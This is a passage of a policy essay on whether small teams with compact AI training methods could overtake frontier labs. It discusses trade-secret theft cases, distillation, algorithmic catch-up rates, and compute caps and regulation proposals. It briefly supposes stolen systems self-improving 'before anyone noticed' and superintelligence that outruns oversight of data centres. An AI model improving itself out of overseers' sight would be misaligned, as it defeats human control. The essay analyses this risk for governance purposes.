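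His essay also gives an older example. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that a reactor could use it to slow them down. Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the Germans, who had other problems. Still, knowing the one measurement that Fermi kept secret would have spared them a serious mistake.

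### One secret, three recipients

The value of a stolen method depends on who receives it. Suppose a small team with thirty chips discovers a method that makes training 100 times more efficient (the top of Aschenbrenner's range) at every scale. The method then reaches a large company, another small group, and a state that owns 10,000 chips.

| Recipient | Chips | Chips the old method would need to match them |
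|---|---|---|
| Large company | 100,000 | 10 million |
| State | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Small group | 30 | 3,000 |

Before the theft, the discoverers' only advantage was a method that let their thirty chips do the work of 3,000, but the large company was still about 33 times ahead. Once the company had the method too, its lead grew to about 3,300 times. The lead would be even larger if the method's advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did.

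A state might want the method because it can't get enough chips. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls had raised the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories about threefold, so a tenfold gain in efficiency would more than make up for them. But a frontier laboratory can still use a method that a state has stolen from it. Both sides would then train equally efficiently, and the one with more chips would be ahead. Any state with a data centre has more chips than a small team, so it could pull ahead if it stole the method from one.

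A small group would have the least use for the method. The group's chips would do the work of 3,000, only a little more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that thieves who lack chips, data or engineers could sell the secret to someone who has them. The researchers make an exception for methods that improve a finished model, such as better ways of fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. These methods need little computing, and anyone can download a capable model to use them on.

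If Byrnes is right that training would take little compute, the small group gains much more, because it could train a human-level system on thirty chips within weeks. The stolen code would then be nearly as useful as the weights, because the thief could soon produce new weights. A large company could still run far more copies, so the small group's version would matter mainly if a few dozen copies could do serious harm by themselves, or could improve themselves quickly before anyone noticed. In that case, guarding data centres and weights would not be enough, because the thief would lack only the code, which is about a megabyte.

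### What the court cases involved

No one is yet publicly known to have caught up by stealing a compact learning algorithm. The best-documented prosecution concerns hardware. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding took more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

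Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that a prosecutor summarised the expert evidence as showing that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer. Google had spent over ten years on that process. Ding's lawyer answered that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The defence also said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them.

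On 20 August the judge threw out half of the verdict, acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding the trade-secret convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, or knew he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

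Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but the public record does not show that he built one. Anyone using a chip design has to find a factory that can make the chips and then buy thousands of them. The case is therefore weak evidence about a program that runs on hardware anyone can rent.

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that departing xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code. A judge dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

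xAI then filed a narrower version about one senior engineer, Xuechen Li, and its chatbot, Grok. The judge dismissed that too, on 15 June, and did not allow xAI to try again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew Li might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it neither had nor wanted xAI's secrets, according to The American Bazaar's *Judge dismisses Musk’s xAI lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li.

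The suit against OpenAI ended before trial, so nobody tested whether xAI's code would have helped a competitor. It probably would have helped OpenAI less than most companies, since OpenAI already had a frontier training program. These cases are also a biased sample. Companies sue when they notice a loss and can name a suspect, but an idea that an employee remembers and uses elsewhere may leave no evidence.

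### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn from a model without having its code or weights. In *distillation*, a developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one to produce similar answers. Companies often distill their own models, and many forbid competitors to distill them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, later said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. No court has confirmed these accusations.

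If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. The copied answers can be much more useful per token than ordinary web text, because they show a strong model working through difficult tasks. But a company needs a good model of its own before it can learn from them, and it has to pay for most of that model's training.

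Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much. Chinese researchers make real innovations, and she warned against basing policy on the assumption that their progress comes only from theft. If she is right, nobody can tell from a Chinese model's quality how much distillation contributed to it.

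A small team with a secret method could prevent distillation by keeping its system private, but it would give up income from customers. If it sold access, rivals could train on the system's answers and would learn that something new was possible.

### What happened when the method was public

Google published the transformer in June 2017, so anyone could use it. A year later OpenAI released the first GPT, after training it for a month on eight graphics processors. A fairly small organisation could therefore quickly build something new from the idea. OpenAI then needed far more computing for each successor, and by the time it released ChatGPT in November 2022 it had raised a billion dollars from Microsoft. Google used transformers to improve its search engine and translation, but did not release a competing chatbot until March 2023. By then most of the transformer's eight inventors had left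 Google to start companies.

The inventor of a short method therefore may not profit most from it, even if the inventor is a large company. But because Google published the transformer, we can't use this case to judge how long its lead would have lasted if it had kept the method secret.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a better test. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It published charts in which accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think, but it kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

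DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method. One of the main ingredients, a form of reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources, came from work DeepSeek had published in February 2024.

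Turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 H800-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $294,000. That is about 5% of the chip time used to train V3. Thirty H800s could do the same work in about seven months, but only because DeepSeek had already trained V3.

Much smaller groups soon reproduced parts of the result. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley used the same kind of training to teach a model with 3 billion weights to solve an arithmetic puzzle, for under $30. A group led by Stanford took an open model with 32 billion weights and trained it on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat the o1 preview on competition mathematics. Both groups started from Qwen models, which Alibaba had trained on trillions of tokens and given away. The reasoning method was cheap to copy because Alibaba had already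 paid for the expensive initial training. A group copying a method that replaced language models entirely would have to pay for all the training itself, which would be an obstacle unless the method was as cheap to train as Byrnes expects.

OpenAI's lead looks longer if it began before the o1 preview. News reports in November 2023 described an early OpenAI project, Q*, that did well on simple mathematics. If Q* led to o1, as later reports said, then OpenAI was ahead for about 14 months, including ten in which outsiders had only rumours. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out, so DeepSeek had caught up with a model that OpenAI was already about to replace. A large laboratory can stay ahead this way even if each of its methods gives it a lead of only a few months, but a small team with one big idea would need that idea's lead to last.

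### How long could the first owner stay ahead?

The length of a lead depends on two delays:

lead = time until a rival learns the method + time the rival needs to put it to use

A rival can learn a secret method by discovering it independently, inferring it from a product or receiving a leak. A small team might keep a short method secret far longer than a large company, because fewer people could leak it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team sells nothing and the rest of the field has a 10% chance of rediscovering its method each year. If ten people know the method and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, leaks add roughly another 10%. A rival would then learn it after about five years on average, instead of ten without leaks. If a thousand equally discreet people at a large laboratory knew the method, the first leak would come after about five weeks on average.

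The length of the program mostly affects the second delay, the time a rival needs to get the code working. A rival with enough chips might need two months for a compact, self-contained program, but two years for a huge one that depends on special chips and unwritten skills. If rediscovering the method would take ten years, a rival that stole the code on the first day would avoid that wait but still be two months behind the discoverers with the compact program, or two years behind with the huge one.

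Someone who stole o1's method on the day of the preview would have gained at most about four months on DeepSeek. Byrnes expects the simple core of intelligence to be hard to discover and easy to use, which would make it far more dangerous to lose. That ease of use would also make its first owner's lead fragile. A two-month lead would be enough if the system became superintelligent in a week, the fast end of Byrnes's range. If the rise took eighteen months, a company that obtained the code early on would have more than a year to use its far larger supply of chips to overtake the small team.

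## How fast does the cost fall for small groups, and what could rules do?

A small group can still reach a capability some years after the companies that had it first, because training an AI system to a given level keeps getting cheaper. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to chips that do more arithmetic per dollar, doubling about every two years, and to better algorithms that need less arithmetic. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

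### Estimates of the rate

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, then

years needed = log(cost at first ÷ cost later) ÷ log(yearly factor)

A fall in cost from $1 billion to $1 million is a factor of 1,000. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP also uses about 1,000 times as much compute as thirty H100s can supply in three months. A small team would therefore wait roughly as long to repeat such a run on its own chips as it would for the cost to fall that far.

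Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025 for developers catching up with a level somebody else had already reached.

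The researcher took a series of scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each score, he picked out every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute was falling. The rates ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

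For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on the tests. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model costs more to run, despite being smaller, because it reasons at length before answering.

A critic objected that a few inefficient models produced the high figures. If the first model to reach a score wastes a lot of compute, the next one makes progress look very fast. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched xAI's Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute, but algorithms hadn't improved that much in a week. The critic mainly blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When the researcher left both out, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic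 then withdrew the claim that those two models caused the high figures, but still thought the average was too sensitive to single models and preferred the median. Their predictions for the following year differed little, with the researcher expecting a 20-fold fall and the critic about a 13-fold one.

The threefold and 16-fold figures also measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, while the MIRI figures include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The MIRI figures also include models trained on the answers of stronger models, a method that helps only followers. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests.

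For a group whose compute never grows, the rate may be lower than threefold. Forethought reports an estimate that, at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, better algorithms reduced the compute needed 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, halving it about every 13 months. Nearly all of the gain came from the transformer.

| What the rate describes | Yearly fall in compute | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
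| Pretraining at a fixed small scale, 2017–2025 | 1.9× | 10.8 |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 6.3 |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 (median) | 16× | 2.5 |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 (weighted average) | 60× | 1.7 |

These times assume that chips don't get cheaper. If chip performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the 6.3 years become 4.8. The times also cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments a group needs to do that run well.

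The 16-fold rate is probably the best guide for a group that can train on a stronger model's answers. A group pursuing an entirely different method, as Byrnes expects, would have no stronger model of the same kind to learn from. These rates all come from language models, so none of them describes that group's progress.

### The same improvement helps the leaders

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training: more developers can reach a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and every developer gets better performance for the same money (the *performance effect*).

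Suppose a capability first costs $1 billion to train, and the cost falls 16-fold a year. A company willing to spend $30 million can train it after about 15 months, and a team with $1 million can do so after two and a half years. By then the original company can spend its $1 billion on a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start, so the small team is no closer to the leader.

The leaders' budgets have also grown. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. A team whose budget stayed the same fell further behind, even if it used every published improvement.

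Pilz and colleagues also consider abilities that appear abruptly once performance passes a threshold. When a more efficient method first makes such an ability possible, the developers with the most compute are likely to be the only ones who can use it. A sharp threshold would therefore favour a small team only if the team knew about the method and the large companies did not. The model initially assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. Pilz and colleagues relax this by noting that large companies increasingly keep their improvements secret, which is the reverse of a small team having a secret of its own.

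In exceptional cases, a small budget is enough from the start. An early version of the protein-folding program AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which thirty H100s can now do in a few hours. Some specialised biological tools could be dangerous without needing much more compute than that. But these systems are narrow and would not give their makers a general lead.

### When small developers catch up

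The performance effect matters less when there is little left to gain. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so spending a thousand times more on the problem today gains a company almost nothing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out which measures of performance behave like this. It compares a frontier developer that spends more every year with one whose budget is fixed, assuming both benefit from better chips and algorithms.

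They call a measure "meek" if the difference between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any score with an upper limit is meek, because both developers get closer and closer to the limit. A score without a limit, if it grows smoothly enough, is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. To see why, suppose that after t years the frontier developer has bᵗ units of compute and the other has aᵗ, with b larger than a. The difference between the two values of log(log C) is

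log(t × log b) − log(t × log a) = log(log b ÷ log a)

The t cancels out, so at this rate of growth the gap stays the same. If the score grows more slowly, the gap closes.

The same pair of models can be converging on one measure and diverging on another. Suppose both developers start with a model that gets 90% of the steps in a long task right. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows threefold a year from better methods. The frontier developer's grows 12-fold, because it also buys four times as much compute each year. At typical scaling exponents, halving the error rate takes about 90 times more compute. If a single mistake ruins the task, these figures give:

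| Year | Steps right: fixed budget | Steps right: frontier | Length of task completed half the time: fixed budget | Length of task completed half the time: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 5 | 95.7% | 98.5% | 16 steps | 47 steps |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 37 steps | 318 steps |
| 20 | 99.7% | 99.995% | 204 steps | about 14,600 steps |

The accuracy gap widens to about three percentage points and then almost disappears, but the frontier developer starts level on task length and ends up about 70 times ahead. A user would eventually find the cheaper model good enough for checking short pieces of code, but would still pay for the frontier model to do a year-long project without supervision.

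Some dangers depend on a fixed threshold. If a model can guide a beginner through the key steps of making a biological weapon, a much better model may add little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues point out that many developers could eventually reach such a threshold, even if only frontier companies can now. A small group that reached one could do serious harm while remaining far behind in general. Other dangers either have no obvious limit, such as how many computers an attacker can break into at once, or depend on the attacker being better than the defender.

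If frontier companies kept all their improvements secret, and nobody else found them, the small developer would gain only from cheaper chips.

### How far behind are open models?

A small group can avoid training costs altogether by downloading an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its weights. Such models have often matched expensive private ones within a year, according to research that Fogelson and colleagues cite. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models trailed private ones by about a year, and in October 2025 that they trailed by an average of about three months on an index that combines many tests. The later estimate is now more than a year old, and a general index can hide larger gaps on particular tasks.

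Many of the best open-weight models come from well-funded Chinese companies with large computers, so a short lag does not mean that small teams can train models nearly as well as the frontier companies. A team with thirty H100s could hold two copies of Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi K2 in memory at one byte per weight, but could not have trained it. Publishing the weights gives the team and every competitor the same capable system on the same day.

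Slow spread and a sudden jump therefore create different problems. If a capability takes two and a half years to reach small groups, companies and governments have that long to learn what it can do and to prepare using better models. For instance, a company could find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. Pilz and colleagues recommend that large developers test for dangerous capabilities during this interval and share what they find. They also warn that defence may not be possible everywhere, since even a better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

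A small team that jumped ahead would remove the interval, because nobody else would have seen the capability and defenders would have only weaker systems. In Byrnes's scenario, the same system could become superintelligent within two years or much sooner. The annual rates in the table are not evidence against this, because they describe how quickly others follow a leader who is already visible.

### What a cap on training assumes

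MIRI's technical governance team has proposed an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. As Forethought describes it, the agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used about three times that much compute, so the cap would rule out repeating it. A team with 30 H100s would need more than two and a half years of continuous training to reach the limit. The agreement would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

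A fixed cap on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. MIRI's team therefore also wants to restrict research on algorithms. It concedes that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but considers the ban necessary here.

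Forethought thinks the ban is less necessary than that calculation implies. The threefold rate comes from years when training runs were growing quickly. If most improvements helped mainly because the runs were growing, progress would be slower under a cap. At the fixed-scale rate of 1.9-fold a year, the hundredfold improvement would take more than seven years instead of four. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than its designers supposed and governments would have less need to monitor researchers.

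The faster catch-up rates don't refute this, because under a worldwide cap nobody could train new, stronger models for smaller developers to learn from. Smaller developers could still learn from models trained before the cap, so progress in the first years might be faster than the fixed-scale rate.

The opposite policy looks weaker by the same reasoning. A plan called *AI 2040* would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing the improvement of algorithms. Forethought doubts that anyone could hold algorithms back under this plan, because a method that gains from scale becomes easier to notice as computing power grows. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, a good implementation would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, but even a bad one might be 100 times as efficient, so a researcher would need little skill to see that it was worth pursuing.

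Forethought's argument is based mainly on pretraining and may not hold for reinforcement learning. A compute cap also does little to stop people from discovering methods, as opposed to using them at full scale. For about half of the methods Barnett studied, the first published experiments took no more compute than training GPT-2, which is roughly a thousandth of the proposed cap.

If Byrnes is right, the cap would be almost irrelevant. The training run he expects would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit. It would fit on ten H100s, which is also below the proposed threshold for monitored clusters. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that it is probably better for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what code they run, but "only marginally helpful", because tens of thousands of groups could manage without a giant data centre.

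Byrnes thinks the dangerous work is researchers trying out toy models and publishing what they learn. Restrictions on research would at least address that, but he considers them so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time. He also worries about campaigns that focus on language models, because researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies, and he thinks they sincerely believe they are.

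Forethought and Byrnes disagree about which rule is useful because they expect different algorithms. If capability keeps depending on scale, governments can limit it by regulating large computers, which are few and hard to hide. If a compact method works on ten chips, they would have to control the ideas, which is impractical without watching a great many researchers. A government unsure who is right could still use a cap to limit language models, but it should not rely on the cap against a brain-like method.

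### Proposals for the largest laboratories

Company leaders' proposals in November 2026 focus on the frontier. Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined possible American legislation in five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the rules as applying to "all frontier AI companies".

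Amodei's speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Small language-model developers would have little chance to overtake the company during that wait. Even if their costs fell 16-fold a year, they would only halve in 90 days, and a team with thirty chips starts with thousands of times less computing power.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep humans in control while AI continues to improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and give up human control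 over the future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as calling that promise "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Such promises and limits bind only those who accept them, and nobody would ask an unknown team to do so.

A draft bill written by Anthropic, which circulated in Congress in October, sets the threshold for frontier AI at 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point that it would cover more companies over time, because a training run of that size costs around $23 million at $3 per H100-hour and would cost about $4 million in five years if chips keep improving at their usual rate.

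The same compute threshold would also miss more capable systems over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in five years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP using only about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which thirty H100s can perform in about six weeks. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more start-ups doing ordinary work, yet leave out small teams whose systems match today's frontier. Leaving them out is tolerable if only the most capable systems of each period need supervision, but not if systems become dangerous at a fixed level of capability.

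Measuring capability directly would avoid part of this problem. Pachocki wants to base shared safety standards on perplexity, the measure behind OpenAI's loss figures. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better basis than compute alone, since greater efficiency seems to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. But a developer has to run the test and report the result, which a secretive team would not do. Perplexity could also be misleading for a system that does not learn mainly by predicting text, since such a system might predict OpenAI's code poorly and still be able to run a company.

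### What would undermine the focus on large laboratories?

Focusing rules on a few companies makes sense as long as new capabilities appear there first, and the recent record mostly suggests they do. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Whatever the mix of compute and better methods behind this, it happened at one of the largest laboratories.

The strongest contrary evidence would be a small team using a few dozen chips to train a system from scratch that matched frontier models across many unrelated tasks. The two tiny models of 2025 don't qualify because each worked only on a narrow set of puzzles. A small model trained on a larger one's answers wouldn't qualify either, because it depends on the larger model having been trained first.

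Weaker evidence could come sooner. Researchers could test whether a new method's advantage over transformers holds up at small budgets and on several kinds of task, or appears only in large runs. They could also repeat MIRI's analysis without models that learned from stronger ones. If the compute needed still fell 16-fold a year, small developers would be catching up largely through better algorithms, and a rule that relied on large computers would not stay useful as long. A confirmed theft of a compact, powerful training program would matter too, because the companies under supervision would no longer be the only ones able to use it.

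Byrnes expects superintelligence to come before any product, so regulators who wait for a small team to release a frontier system may wait too long. On his account, the useful warning would come earlier, from small published experiments in which a new learning algorithm does something language models can't. People who monitor only data centres would have no reason to look at those experiments.
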